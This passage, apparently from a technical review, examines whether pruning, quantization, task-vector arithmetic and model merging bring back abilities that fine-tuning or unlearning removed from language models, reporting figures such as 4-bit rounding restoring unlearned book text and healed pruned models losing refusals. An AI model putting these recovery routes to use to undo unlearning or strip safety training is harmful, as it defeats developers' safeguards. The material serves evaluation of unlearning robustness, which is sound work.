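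In models pruned past the abrupt drop, healing brought prediction error on web text most of the way back to normal, but MMLU accuracy stayed at chance. A pruned model can therefore predict ordinary text quite well without having regained its knowledge, and a developer who tracks only prediction error would not notice that the knowledge is still missing.

Pruning harmed mathematical ability more. The largest Llama 2 model got worse at school mathematics problems (the GSM8K set) with any amount of pruning, even after retraining. MMLU scores held up even when the model had to write out its reasoning before answering, so small errors accumulating over long answers may not explain the drop in mathematics. Gromov and colleagues therefore suggest that the deeper layers matter more for reasoning than for storing facts, though they ran this comparison on only one model.

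### Function calling and mathematics in small models

Even much lighter cuts damage small models. In *What Breaks and What Comes Back*, Dhoka, Pandhare and colleagues (2026) removed between two and seven layers from four models with 1.2 to 1.7 billion weights. The pruned models kept at most 5% of their original score in function calling (writing correct commands for other software) and at most 7% in mathematics. They kept 57% to 87% of their MMLU scores, but much of that came from guessing. After a correction for chance, the Llama model had kept none of its measured knowledge and the SmolLM2 model had kept 68%.

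The researchers retrained each model on equal parts of six kinds of data. The table shows each model's score before and after retraining, as a share of its original score.

| Model | Function calling: pruned | After 1 million tokens | After 4.48 million | Mathematics: pruned | After 1 million tokens | After 4.48 million |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 0% | 88% | 90% | 7% | 38% | 58% |
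| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 0% | 54% | 62% | 0% | 21% | 29% |
| SmolLM2 1.7B | 5% | 93% | 77% | 6% | 15% | 34% |
| OLMo 2 1B | 4% | 97% | 98% | 2% | 21% | 37% |

The retraining used very little data. A million tokens split six ways leaves about 170,000 for function calling, which was enough to restore most of that ability in three of the four models.

But the retraining data closely resembled the tests. The mathematics questions, for example, came from the training portion of GSM8K, the same dataset that supplied the test questions. The unpruned parent model wrote the answers, and the researchers kept only those that passed a check, such as having the right final number. They acknowledge that the results may overstate recovery on other tasks that need the same abilities.

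Some of the gain was also new learning. The Llama model's score for producing correctly structured data rose to 149% of the original, and the gain beyond the original score can't be recovery. There was no comparison model that had never learned function calling, so it is unknown how the training needed to restore this ability compares with the training needed to learn it from scratch. Still, a correction to the model's activations that involved no training also restored part of the function calling, so some of that ability must have survived pruning. Much of the initial failure was probably due to formatting, since the pruned Llama model wrote a readable command for only 6% of the prompts and the pruned Qwen model for none.

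Mathematical ability returned slowly, and short retraining runs were a poor guide to how much would return. Dhoka and colleagues ran trials of up to 300,000 tokens and fitted curves to the results. The curves implied that mathematics scores, as a share of the original, would level off after rising 10 percentage points for the Qwen model and 4 for the SmolLM2 model. Longer retraining brought them to 29% and 34%. For the Llama model, the curve was too optimistic, predicting full recovery at 4.48 million tokens.

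Recovery also depends on which weights the retraining changes. With the same data and budget, the Qwen model's weakest ability was at 6% of its original score when the researchers trained only the last three layers, and at 21% when they trained adapters in every layer.

Refusals are easy to lose in this process. The models refused 66% to 97% of unsafe requests before pruning and 29% to 51% after. Under one healing plan that left out safety examples, the healed Qwen model refused 50%, compared with 97% for its parent. The researchers didn't check whether the answers were harmful, and a damaged model may give useless ones. But a developer who heals a pruned model only on the wanted task could restore its abilities without restoring its refusals.

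### General knowledge from financial headlines

The experiments described so far retrained models on general text or on material close to the tests. The headline classifiers made from Qwen3-32B test whether general knowledge returns even when all the retraining is on one narrow task, which would be more surprising.

Ghita and colleagues cut the parent model to half its size by removing both layers and channels. Its score fell from 83.61 to 40.30 on MMLU and from 65.54 to 17.17 on MMLU-Pro, a harder test with more multi-step reasoning. They then trained the pruned model on headlines that the parent had classified. The training data contained only the class names in some runs and also included the parent's written reasoning about each headline in others.

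The researchers either trained a small adapter or changed the model's main weights. When they changed the main weights, they used distillation from the unpruned parent, with the loss

L = (1/N) · Σ KL(p_parent ‖ p_student)

where the sum runs over the N tokens of the answer and KL measures how far the probabilities of the student, here the pruned model, are from the parent's. With written reasoning, a plain average gives almost no weight to the class name. If the reasoning takes 500 tokens and the class name takes two, the class name accounts for 0.4% of the loss, and in practice training became unstable. Ghita and colleagues therefore averaged the two parts separately and gave each half the weight.

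The effect on general knowledge depended on what the training data contained:

| What the training changed | Class names only | Class names and reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Adapter | MMLU stays near the pruned level | MMLU rises |
| Main weights | MMLU falls as headlines are added | MMLU rises |

The second row is the fairer comparison, because the two adapters also differed in size and placement.

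Exact scores are available only for separate runs, in which the researchers pruned the model in stages and trained it on headlines with reasoning after each stage. In one run, they cut the model to 73% of its size, trained it on 25,000 headlines, cut it to 50% and trained it on another 50,000. It then scored 51.42 on MMLU and 24.97 on MMLU-Pro. The recovery fractions are 0.26 and 0.16, measured from the scores of the model cut in half in one step. These fractions are rough because pruning in stages may have done less damage to begin with.

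Most of the MMLU gain probably comes from reactivated knowledge. An explanation of why a headline concerns a dividend might help with a few of the test's business questions, but it contains no anatomy or law, which the test also covers. In this respect, the experiment resembles the unlearning tests on held-out facts.

Ghita and colleagues suggest that the reasoning helped by keeping the pruned model close to the parent's broader behaviour. But it may have helped simply by giving the model more general text to train on. A class name takes only a few tokens, while the reasoning can run to hundreds or thousands of tokens of general prose, all with the parent's full probabilities attached. Including prompts, the 75,000 headlines in the staged run come to roughly 400 million tokens, similar to the amount of web text in the 2024 layer-removal experiments. There was no comparison with an equal amount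 of ordinary prose, so we don't know whether the reasoning itself mattered.

Training on reasoning produced the best headline classifiers, but it also brought back abilities the task doesn't need. This is a problem for a developer who wants a durable restriction.

### How small does the model have to be?

The next table shows one model that Ghita and colleagues cut in four equal steps, training it on headlines and reasoning after each. The fourth column gives the share of the parent's above-chance MMLU score that remained, calculated from the published scores. The last column shows how often the model chose the same class as its parent.

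| Size | Weights (billions) | MMLU | Above-chance score kept | MMLU-Pro | Agreement on headlines |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 32.8 | 83.6 | 100% | 65.5 | 100% |
| 79% | 25.9 | 76.5 | 88% | 54.2 | 88.2% |
| 58% | 19.0 | 62.1 | 63% | 33.9 | 88.3% |
| 37% | 12.1 | 40.9 | 27% | 14.0 | 75.7% |
| 16% | 5.2 | 26.9 | 3% | 9.0 | 87.9% |

At 16% of its original size, the model classified headlines about as well as at 79%, but it had almost no measurable general knowledge. Its MMLU score fell gradually towards chance, without a sharp threshold like the one in the 2024 experiments. In runs with other step sizes, the score was 33.8 at 27% of the original size and 29.1 at 19%. Pruning in one step instead of several made little difference to the MMLU score at the final size.

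The dip in headline agreement at 37% shows that a single measurement can mislead. In another run, agreement fell even lower, to 7.2%, when the model was at 36% of its original size. After the researchers cut the model to 22% and retrained it, agreement rose to 87.3%. The probabilities it assigned to the classes stayed reasonable throughout, so at 36% it could most likely still tell the classes apart but not write its answer in the required format.

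It is unclear whether the smallest classifier has lost its general knowledge for good, because it was trained only on headlines. Retraining it on general text would be a much stronger test, but nobody did this.

### What a pruned model inherits

A pruned model that scores at chance can still hold a lot of useful information. In *Small LLMs*, Xu, Lu and colleagues (2026) trained a model with eight billion weights on 200 billion tokens, pruned it in several ways and retrained each pruned model on another 50 billion. For each pruned model, they also trained a reference model of the same shape on the same 50 billion tokens, starting from random weights. They averaged each model's scores over eight tests of common sense, science and reading, on which guessing would give about 34%. The unpruned parent model scored 68.6%.

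| What was cut to reach half size | Right after pruning | After retraining | Reference model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Layers | 41.5% | 64.4% | 60.7% |
| Channels | 33.5% | 66.3% | 59.9% |
| Individual weights (Wanda) | 64.3% | 68.1% | 61.6% |

The second model had collapsed, with its perplexity on web text rising from 15.8 to 24,686. Yet after retraining, it scored 6.4 points higher than a model trained from scratch.

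The second model's recovery fraction is 0.93, but its reference model reached 59.9%, so about four fifths of the apparent recovery could have come from new learning. New learning can explain much less of the recovery when retraining uses only a few million tokens, because a model can't learn a broad range of subjects from so little text.

The inherited weights helped most early in retraining. The pruned model, with half its layers removed, reached 60.7% after 10 billion tokens, while the reference model needed about five times as many (50 billion). The pruned model reached 67.0% after 250 billion tokens, and the reference model needed at most twice as many (between 250 and 500 billion).

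In Xu and colleagues' experiments, the advantage of starting from a pruned model nearly vanished at the most extreme cut, which removed about 81% of the weights, but only when the pruning removed layers. Their summary reports the loss without limiting it to this kind of pruning. With layers removed, the lead over the reference model shrank from 3.7 points at half size to 1.2, then 0.7, and finally −0.2, when two of 32 layers were left. With channels removed, the leads were 6.4, 8.0, 5.0 and 5.1 points. Each result comes from a single training run, so differences of a few tenths mean little, but the contrast at the smallest size, where both pruned models had 1.5 billion weights, is clear.

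This makes it doubtful that the smallest headline classifier's general knowledge is absent. It still has 33 of its parent's 64 layers, each about half as wide as before. In that respect it is closer to the models that lost channels than to the one with two layers. General retraining might well restore its knowledge with less training than a new model of that size would need. But Xu and colleagues measured such reductions in runs of at least 10 billion tokens, far more than a brief round of retraining uses. Someone with a small budget may be unable to recover most of the classifier's general knowledge, even if traces remain.

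### Can pruning remove one skill and keep another?

The classifiers lost general knowledge because they became small, but a developer might prefer to delete only the parts of a model that aren't needed for its task. Michaud and colleagues tried this in small networks that had learned two unrelated composite puzzles. They deleted the neurons that mattered least for the first puzzle, then trained each network on that puzzle for 1,000 steps. That is too few steps to learn the puzzle from scratch, so any recovery showed that part of the original solution had survived.

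Even after the heaviest pruning that preserved a network's ability to solve the first puzzle, a little more training could often restore some of its ability to solve the second. The two skills shared neurons, to an extent that depended on the network's random starting weights, but in some networks the same pruning reliably removed the second skill.

They got better results by first training the network on the wanted puzzle with an added penalty called group lasso:

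R = Σ_g √(Σ θ_i²)

The inner sum runs over the weights θ_i that belong to one neuron g, and the outer sum over all neurons. This penalty pushes a neuron's weights towards zero with the same total force however small they become, whereas a penalty on squared weights weakens as the weights shrink. The constant force tends to eliminate neurons that the wanted puzzle doesn't use. After 10,000 steps of this training, the researchers could prune the network more heavily without losing the first puzzle, and they couldn't recover the second at any level of pruning.

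The method has not been tested the same way in a language model. Michaud and colleagues pruned a Llama model with about a billion weights to specialise it in Python code. Group lasso made the model easier to prune, but pruning it without group lasso and then retraining it on Python seemed more efficient. They didn't measure what any version could do outside Python, and they say the work would be more complete if they had.

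The Python experiment suggests that targeted pruning removes less than it seems to. After moderate retraining, models that had lost randomly chosen components did as well on Python as models that had lost the components least important for it. If Python had depended on its own set of neurons, random pruning should have hurt Python performance more than targeted pruning did. The retraining may have been strong enough to hide an initial difference. Either way, a developer can't assume that the components least important for Python are the ones that hold the model's other abilities.

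### Quantization

Quantization rounds each weight to one of 2^b values, where b is the number of bits. If the weights lie between −R and R and the permitted values are evenly spaced, the rounding error is at most

R / (2^b − 1)

If weights are rounded to evenly spaced values from −0.3 to 0.3, the largest rounding error is 0.02 at 4 bits and 0.1 at 2 bits. A weight of 0.05 becomes 0.06 at 4 bits but doubles to 0.1 at 2 bits. Small errors may do little harm, because errors in different weights partly cancel when a neuron adds up thousands of inputs.

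A developer can retrain a quantized model by keeping its rounded weights fixed and training an adapter to offset the errors. Gromov and colleagues retrained all their pruned models this way, after quantizing them to 4 bits. Even with a third of their layers missing and the remaining weights rounded, Llama 2 models kept most of their scores on MMLU, a test of general knowledge.

Because the two kinds of damage occurred together, the experiment can't show how much harm the rounding did or how much of it the training repaired. It also doesn't cover 2 or 3 bits, where the errors are far larger. But rounding doesn't target any subject and leaves each weight near its old value, so moderate quantization probably hinders recovery less than pruning does. Rounding can even erase small differences between two models, including those produced by unlearning.

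## Can compression undo unlearning?

Compression can undo unlearning, even when the person compressing the model doesn't intend it to. For example, a developer makes a model unlearn a set of books, checks that it no longer repeats them, and releases the weights. A user then rounds the weights to 4 bits so that the model fits on a small graphics card. Much of the text comes back, even though the user didn't retrain the model and may not have known that it ever contained the books.

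Recovery through simple rounding is unusually clear evidence of what an unlearned model's weights still hold. Unlike retraining, rounding uses no data, so whatever it brings back must already have been in the model.

### How rounding erases a small change

A common form of quantization replaces each weight w with

Q(w) = Δ · round(w / Δ), where Δ = max|w| / 2^(b−1)

Here b is the number of bits, max|w| is the largest absolute weight in the group, and Δ is the step between permitted values. If max|w| is 0.4, the step at 4 bits is 0.4 / 8 = 0.05.

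Suppose a weight is 0.312 in the parent model and unlearning moves it to 0.318:

- Parent: 0.312 / 0.05 = 6.24, which rounds to 6, so the stored weight is 0.30.
- Unlearned: 0.318 / 0.05 = 6.36, which also rounds to 6, so the stored weight is 0.30.

Rounding has erased the change. It would have survived only if unlearning had pushed the weight past 0.325, the midpoint between 0.30 and 0.35. A weight that started at 0.322 would need to move only 0.003 to get there, while one that started at 0.276 would need to move 0.049. A change of a full step, 0.05, always survives. At 8 bits the step is 16 times smaller, or 0.003125, so the weight's values before and after unlearning round to 0.3125 and 0.31875 and stay different.

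Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Catastrophic Failure of LLM Unlearning via Quantization*, argue that quantization can undo unlearning because developers try not to damage the rest of the model. Developers add a retain term and use low learning rates, such as 0.00001 on one common benchmark, compared with 0.0003 for ordinary training of an eight-billion-weight Llama 3. The weights barely change, so the quantized unlearned model is nearly the same as the quantized parent, which still contains most of the material meant to be unlearned.

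Mishra and Mehreen (2026), in *QUAIL*, measured how little unlearning changes a model's weights. They applied an unlearning method called gradient difference to a Llama 2 model with seven billion weights. About 83% of the weights didn't change, and the average change was 0.00003. When the unlearned model and its parent were rounded to 4 bits, with a separate step size for each weight matrix, 99.94% of the weights had the same value in both.

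The share of identical weights at 8 bits was 99.00%, yet 8-bit rounding usually leaves unlearning intact, so this share alone is a poor guide to whether unlearning survives. In a model with seven billion weights, the 1% that differ amount to 70 million, which may be enough to keep the knowledge suppressed, while 0.06% is only about 4 million. Rounding also enlarges the few changes that cross a midpoint, since each becomes at least a full step.

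### What came back at 4 bits

Zhang and colleagues mainly used MUSE, a benchmark with two text collections, BBC news articles and the Harry Potter novels. They started from seven-billion-weight models fine-tuned on one of the collections. They then applied gradient ascent and NPO, each alone and with one of two additions to protect other knowledge, either ordinary training on the retain set or a KL penalty for departing from the parent's predictions on that set.

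At full precision, the models retained an average of 21% of the knowledge they were meant to forget across the four protected methods, and rounding to 4 bits raised this to 83%. At 8 bits, they behaved much as they did at full precision. The table shows how closely the models continued passages from the novels, on a scale from 0 to 100.

| Model | Full precision | 8 bits | 4 bits |
|---|---|---|---|
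| Parent | 99.8 | 99.0 | 85.3 |
| Reference model, not trained on the novels | 14.3 | | 13.6 |
| Gradient ascent with retain training | 0.0 | 0.8 | 17.9 |
| Gradient ascent with KL penalty | 13.0 | 12.4 | 75.6 |
| NPO with retain training | 0.4 | 0.9 | 66.0 |
| NPO with KL penalty | 12.4 | 11.7 | 70.9 |

At 4 bits, the model in the third row regained most of its knowledge of the novels, though not their exact wording. Its score on questions about the novels rose from 2.9 to 33.7, compared with 36.8 for the quantized parent and 24.1 for the quantized reference model. Its exact-wording score of 17.9 was close to the reference model's, so the unlearning would look successful on that measure alone.

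The 83% average needs some care because the percentage retained depends on which parent model is the baseline. In their main example, Zhang and colleagues say that gradient ascent with a KL penalty retained 13% before rounding and 89% after. The 89% is the rounded model's score of 75.6 divided by the quantized parent's 85.3. Measured against the unquantized parent, it would be 76%. The quantized parent is the better baseline for judging whether rounding undid the unlearning, while the unquantized parent is better for judging how much of the text a user could extract.

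Gradient ascent without protection scored zero at every precision, but only because it had destroyed the model. The result also doesn't depend on crude rounding, since GPTQ and AWQ, which use sample text to reduce quantization errors, gave almost the same scores on the news articles.

Recovery was weaker on RWKU, a benchmark about famous people. Gradient ascent had lowered the score on questions about them from 76.4 to 27.6, and 4-bit rounding raised it to 49.3, a recovery fraction of 0.44. The fraction was 0.16 for NPO and 0.43 for a model trained to reply that it didn't know the answer. These fractions are probably a little low, because they use the unquantized parent as the target.

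### Deleting the smallest weights

Pruning can have the same effect. An informal experiment posted on a forum in 2026, which has not been peer reviewed, tested both kinds of compression on Llama 3.1 with eight billion weights. The experimenter made the model unlearn a tenth of TOFU's fictitious authors, then either rounded the weights or set the smallest ones to zero, without retraining. The score was the average probability a model gave to the correct answers about the forgotten authors. It was 0.992 for the model that knew all the authors and 0.104 for a reference model that had never seen the forgotten ones.

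| Method | Unlearned | 8 bits | 4 bits | Smallest 10% removed | Smallest 20% removed | Smallest 30% removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient difference | 0.028 | 0.033 | 0.672 | 0.187 | 0.979 | 0.938 |
| SimNPO | 0.088 | 0.096 | 0.210 | 0.112 | 0.333 | 0.935 |
| RMU | 0.067 | 0.083 | 0.649 | 0.124 | 0.963 | 0.940 |

After 30% of their weights were pruned, all three models assigned the unlearned answers nearly the same probability as before unlearning. Pruning adds no facts to a model, so the answers must have survived in the remaining weights.

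Deleting small weights can reverse some of the changes made by unlearning. If unlearning moves a weight from 0.0001 to 0.0003, pruning sets it to zero, which is closer to its original value than to its new one. The experimenter found that the largest changes fell disproportionately on small weights. In one type of matrix in the gradient-difference model, 76% of the most altered weights were among the smallest tenth. The number format may partly explain this. Common 16-bit formats store small numbers more finely than large ones, so a tiny training update can change a small weight but be rounded away in a large one.

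SimNPO had changed the weights two to four times as much as the other methods, which fits its better resistance to rounding, but SimNPO gave no lasting protection against pruning. One experiment with invented facts can't show how often compression undoes unlearning. Still, the 4-bit results agree with the earlier work, even though this experiment used a different benchmark and a newer model.

The pruned models also remained useful. Gradient difference had lowered the model's general usefulness score to 0.465, compared with 0.648 for the reference model, and removing 20% of the weights raised it to 0.637. In the MUSE experiments, rounding to 4 bits had a similar effect after gradient ascent with a KL penalty, raising the score on news questions the model was supposed to answer from 23.1 to 45.8. A developer who checked only usefulness after compression would see an improvement and have no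 reason to suspect that the forgotten material was back.

### Unlearning that survives rounding

Given the mechanism, an obvious remedy is to change the weights more. In a method they call SURE, Zhang and colleagues raised the learning rate tenfold, but only for the parts of the model that mattered most to the forget set. When SURE was added to NPO with a KL penalty, the 4-bit model scored 16.1 instead of 70.9 on continuing passages from the novels, close to the reference model's 13.6. But the 4-bit model's score on material it was supposed to keep fell from 50.4 to 34.9. In another case, adding SURE reduced the model's scores on separate tests of truthfulness and trivia almost to zero. Zhang and colleagues describe the method as very sensitive to its settings.

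Mishra and Mehreen work on the outputs instead, in what they call quantization-aware unlearning. Let z_k be the score the parent gives to token k on forget-set text, before the model converts scores into probabilities, and z′_k the unlearned model's score. They add the penalty

L_hinge = (1/K) · Σ max(0, ½ − |z′_k − z_k|)

where K is the number of possible tokens. The penalty disappears once every score differs from the parent's by at least half a unit. They reason that such a difference requires weight changes large enough to survive rounding. Their own measurements count against this, because ordinary unlearning had already transformed the model's answers with an average weight change of 0.00003.

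They report that the penalty preserves forgetting at 4 bits, but their results on the news articles don't support this. Lower scores on these articles mean more forgetting. The quantized parent scored 36.2 for repeating passages and 54.4 for answering questions about them, and the quantized model trained without the penalty scored 24.4 and 49.5. With the penalty, the scores ranged from 24.2 to 37.0 and from 47.4 to 53.1, depending on the settings. The best setting was slightly better than no penalty, but it lowered the score on retained material from 49.0 to 45.6. The setting they call most successful scored 35.0 and 49.7, so it preserved almost none of the forgetting.

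A method designed for speed did much better. Di Gennaro, Shevchenko and Yang (2026), in *Fast Unlearning at Scale via Margin Self-Correction*, compare each token of the forgotten text with the few alternatives the model finds most likely. In its simplest form, the margin is

m = z_y − log Σ exp(z_v)

where y is the original token and the sum runs over the alternatives v. A large margin means that the model still strongly prefers the original. Training pushes down only the margins that remain too large and stops when enough of them are small. On the Harry Potter novels this took about a minute on one graphics card.

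They tested several methods at 4 bits. Lower scores mean less of the forgotten material.

| Model at 4 bits | News passages | News questions | Novel passages | Novel questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parent | 46.4 | 54.3 | 94.0 | 38.1 |
| Reference model | 20.1 | 35.4 | 14.0 | 24.4 |
| NPO with KL penalty | 39.4 | 52.2 | 49.2 | 36.0 |
| SimNPO | 37.6 | 48.8 | 71.3 | 34.0 |
| RMU | 21.8 | 36.8 | 8.4 | 11.2 |
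| Margin self-correction | 5.8 | 28.8 | 0.9 | 25.5 |

Margin self-correction stayed near or below the reference model on all four measures. It also weakened other knowledge. At full precision, the score on retained material fell only from 69.1 to 65.3 for the novels, but from 54.9 to 23.1 for the news articles. Di Gennaro and colleagues don't report these scores at 4 bits, so it is unclear how useful the quantized models were.

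It is also unclear why the method's unlearning survived rounding. They trained an adapter, and if they kept it at full precision beside a quantized base model, rounding never changed the weights that produced the unlearning. Their description of the test doesn't specify whether they did this.

The evidence on RMU conflicts. It held up in these tests, but the forum experiment found substantial recovery at 4 bits. So did Zhang and colleagues, whose RMU model's score on passages from the novels rose from 14.2 to 50.5. Their model had lost all its measured knowledge of the retained material before rounding, whereas the one that held up had kept most of it, so the two were probably trained quite differently. The results for SimNPO are just as inconsistent. It was the most resistant to rounding in the forum experiment and the least resistant here on passages from the novels. The choice of unlearning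 method evidently doesn't determine by itself whether the unlearning survives rounding.

Three other replies from 2026 also report success. *KUDA* found no consistent recovery at 8 or 4 bits, though the model lost some general performance at 4. *Quantization-Robust LLM Unlearning via Low-Rank Adaptation* uses adapters to address the same rounding problem. *Quantization-Robust Unlearning through the Lens of Retain-Forget Loss Landscapes Interaction* trains the model so that small shifts in its weights don't bring the knowledge back. This can work only if the weights also move far enough from the parent model's, since two models that round to identical weights give identical answers.

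### Testing the version that will run

A developer who serves a 4-bit model should run the unlearning tests on that model, because passing at full precision is weak evidence that the 4-bit version will pass. If the developer releases the weights, users choose their own compression, so the developer has to test the common choices, including moderate pruning. The developer shouldn't rely on an 8-bit test to cover 4-bit models.

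A compressed unlearned model should be compared with its parent compressed in the same way. On the news articles, the model treated with gradient ascent and a KL penalty scored 33.8 for repeating passages at 4 bits. Its parent scored 58.4 unquantized and 34.2 at 4 bits, so nearly all of the apparent forgetting relative to the unquantized parent was damage from rounding.

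## Can abilities be restored by arithmetic on the weights?

Rounding a model's weights can accidentally undo unlearning, because it erases small differences between the narrowed model and its parent. Someone who has both sets of weights can shrink those differences on purpose, using only addition, subtraction and multiplication. This needs no training data, and in several recent models it restored most of the abilities that fine-tuning had damaged, with little loss of performance on the new task. It failed for a coding model and a theorem prover.

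### Task vectors

Ilharco, Ribeiro and colleagues (2022), in *Editing Models with Task Arithmetic*, introduced the task vector, which is the difference between a model's weights after and before fine-tuning:

τ = θ_narrowed − θ_parent

Suppose a model has only two weights. They are (1.0, 2.0) in the parent and (1.4, 1.5) in the narrowed model, so the task vector is (0.4, −0.5). Adding a multiple of it to the parent gives a new model:

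θ_new = θ_parent + λτ

| λ | Weights | Model |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | (1.4, 1.5) | Narrowed model |
| 0.5 | (1.2, 1.75) | Halfway point |
| 0 | (1.0, 2.0) | Parent |
| −1 | (0.6, 2.5) | Parent moved away from the task |

Values of λ between 0 and 1 interpolate between the two models, and negative values subtract the task from the parent.

Ilharco and colleagues used subtraction to make a model worse at chosen tasks. They fine-tuned CLIP, a model that matches pictures with captions, on eight tasks such as recognising traffic signs. They then subtracted each task vector, the change in weights that fine-tuning produced, from the original model. In the largest version, average accuracy on the subtracted tasks fell from 64.8% to 19.0%, while accuracy on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, fell only from 75.5% to 72.9%. Subtracting random vectors of the same size had much less effect,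 so the direction of the change matters. Subtraction can therefore narrow a model, but anyone who has the vector can reverse this by adding it back.

### Removing an adapter

An adapter is in effect a task vector stored in a separate file. Deleting the file is equivalent to setting λ to 0, so it restores the parent model exactly, no matter how much general ability was lost with the adapter attached.

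That damage can be large. In *Spectral Unforgetting*, Abro and Tahir (2026) trained an adapter for Qwen3.5-4B, a four-billion-weight model, on puzzles about what a pronoun refers to. The adapter raised the puzzle score from 63.9% to 85.5% but lowered the score on HellaSwag, a test of choosing the most sensible continuation of a short passage, from 50.6% to 6.1%. Guessing among the four options would give 25%, so the model had probably stopped answering in the expected form. Removing the adapter would restore the HellaSwag score but lose the gain on the puzzles.

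Abro and Tahir point out that developers merge adapters of this kind into the main weights when they deploy a model. In the two-weight example, a user would receive only (1.4, 1.5) and couldn't tell how much of each number came from the adapter. To undo the merge, the user needs a copy of either the adapter or the parent. A single subtraction then separates the two, apart from small rounding errors.

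### Moving a model back toward its parent

Full fine-tuning changes the main weights directly, so there is no separate file to delete. If the parent model's weights are available, a user can still calculate the task vector and keep only part of it.

Wortsman, Ilharco and colleagues (2021) did this with CLIP in *Robust fine-tuning of zero-shot models*. They fine-tuned it on ImageNet, then tested it on five related collections, including sketches, sculptures and unusual photographs.

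| Model | ImageNet | Average on the five other collections |
|---|---|---|
| Parent | 76.6% | 73.4% |
| Fine-tuned | 86.2% | 68.6% |
| Halfway point | 86.8% | 76.9% |

The halfway model beat the other two on both measures. But all these tests require the same skill, naming what is in a picture, so they don't show that interpolation can restore a quite different ability.

Abro and Tahir ran that test on language models. They fine-tuned all the weights of Qwen3.5-4B and of a Llama model with three billion weights, separately on each of seven tasks, and measured every resulting model on nine other benchmarks. Fine-tuning lowered 30 of the 126 scores by at least three percentage points and raised 55 by at least that much. They then averaged the weights of each fine-tuned model with those of its parent. The table shows the results for three of the Qwen models.

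| Fine-tuned on | Test | Parent | Fine-tuned | Halfway point |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medical exam questions | Same task | 63.1% | 75.3% | 75.4% |
| | School mathematics | 93.0% | 1.1% | 85.9% |
| | Competition mathematics | 53.2% | 26.4% | 59.2% |
| | Trivia | 47.7% | 36.7% | 49.7% |
| Pronoun puzzles | Same task | 63.9% | 89.7% | 85.8% |
| | School mathematics | 93.0% | 57.1% | 91.7% |
| | Science questions | 86.4% | 63.1% | 80.6% |
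| | Trivia | 47.7% | 30.1% | 49.0% |
| Judging answers to questions | Same task | 49.7% | 96.5% | 96.3% |
| | Trivia | 47.7% | 35.9% | 52.9% |
| | Entailment | 84.6% | 73.1% | 82.3% |

For school mathematics, the recovery fraction is 0.92 in the medical model and 0.97 in the pronoun model. The medical model lost no performance on its own task as a result, while the pronoun model lost about four of the 26 points it had gained on its task.

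The medical model's score of 1.1% on school exercises overstates how much mathematical ability it had lost. It still solved a quarter of the competition problems, which are much harder, so it could probably still do most of the school exercises. Training on multiple-choice questions may have changed how it answered the exercises. Interpolation may therefore have restored less ability than the jump from 1.1% to 85.9% suggests.

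Across all 30 damaged scores, averaging recovered 76% of the loss. Abro and Tahir also report that the averaged models retained 97.5% of their scores on the new tasks, but this is a ratio of raw scores and can hide a sizeable loss. For example, on a set of yes-or-no questions that need several steps of reasoning, fine-tuning raised Qwen's score from 71.8% to 77.0%. Averaging then lowered it to 75.0%, which is 97% of the fine-tuned score but a loss of about two fifths of the gain.

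Averaging shrinks every part of the task vector equally. Abro and Tahir propose a more selective method, which splits the change in each weight matrix into simple patterns of different strengths:

Δ = s₁u₁v₁ᵀ + s₂u₂v₂ᵀ + …

Each s is the strength of one pattern, and the vectors u and v describe its shape. For a square matrix, the method keeps patterns more than about 2.9 times as strong as the median and discards the rest. In one matrix of the Llama model, it kept 30 of 3,072 patterns. The rationale is that training has to build strong patterns to learn the task, while the weak ones are mostly accumulated noise.

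This method reversed 81% of the damage, which is within the margin of error of simple averaging. It more clearly outperformed averaging in preserving the improvements that fine-tuning had happened to produce on other benchmarks, keeping 73% of them compared with 56%. It also restored part of the safety training in the Llama model fine-tuned on pronoun puzzles. That model's refusal rate on harmful requests had fallen from 88.0% to 75.5%, and the method raised it to 84.0%. In the medical Qwen model, however, the method lowered the refusal rate from 99.5% to 91.5%, below the parent's 95.0%.

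It is unclear whether the weak patterns generally cause forgetting. Palit and colleagues recovered lost facts by removing the strongest component of each change, which Abro and Tahir keep. The results may differ because the lost facts in Palit and colleagues' study resembled the newly learned ones, whereas most of Abro and Tahir's benchmarks had little to do with the new task. Abro and Tahir also trained each model only once, so some of their individual results may not repeat.

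Two other papers offer some support. *Model Merging* (2026) describes averaging with the parent as a common but less systematically studied way to recover general skills. It mentions language models that lost the ability to follow instructions when trained on animal sounds or robotics, then regained it through averaging. In *Semantic Capability Acquisition and Specialization During Vision-Language Model Fine-Tuning* (2026), a model fine-tuned to identify birds improved from 71.6 to 82.3 on a held-out bird test when its weights were set halfway between the original and fine-tuned values, while its score on the training task stayed at about 91. That result also comes from a single training run.

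Interpolation doesn't always restore lost abilities. *Mapping Post-Training Forgetting in Language Models at Scale* (2025) merged the general Qwen2.5 model with its coding version, each with seven billion weights, and found that this did not reduce forgetting. The paper suggests that the two sets of weights may have been further apart than is usual in merging experiments. *Awakening the Sleeping Agent* (2026) studied Goedel Prover, a model specialised in writing mathematical proofs that a computer can check. The model had almost completely lost its general ability to use software tools, and no merge preserved both tool use and theorem proving. Further training on examples of tool use in theorem proving did restore general tool use, so a failed merge is weak evidence that an ability is absent.

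### Merging with a sibling

A narrowed model can also gain abilities from a sibling, another model fine-tuned from the same parent. The simplest method adds both task vectors to the parent:

θ_merged = θ_parent + λ(τ₁ + τ₂)

If the sibling's weights are (1.1, 2.3), its task vector is (0.1, 0.3). With λ = 1, the merged weights are (1.5, 1.8). In Ilharco and colleagues' CLIP experiments, a model with two task vectors kept on average 98.9% of the accuracy of two separate specialists, and a model with all eight kept 91.2%.

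In *Language Models are Super Mario*, Yu, Yu and colleagues (2023) merged models made from the 13-billion-weight Llama 2, including WizardLM, which follows instructions well but scored almost nothing on school mathematics, and WizardMath, a mathematics specialist.

| Model | Following instructions | School mathematics | Writing code |
|---|---|---|---|
| WizardLM | 67.2% | 2.2% | 36.6% |
| WizardMath | | 64.2% | |
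| Merged | 67.0% | 66.3% | 28.7% |

The merged model was as good at mathematics as the specialist and followed instructions about as well as WizardLM. But the specialist had trained on mathematics and could have supplied all of that mathematical ability, so the result doesn't show that WizardLM had a suppressed ability.

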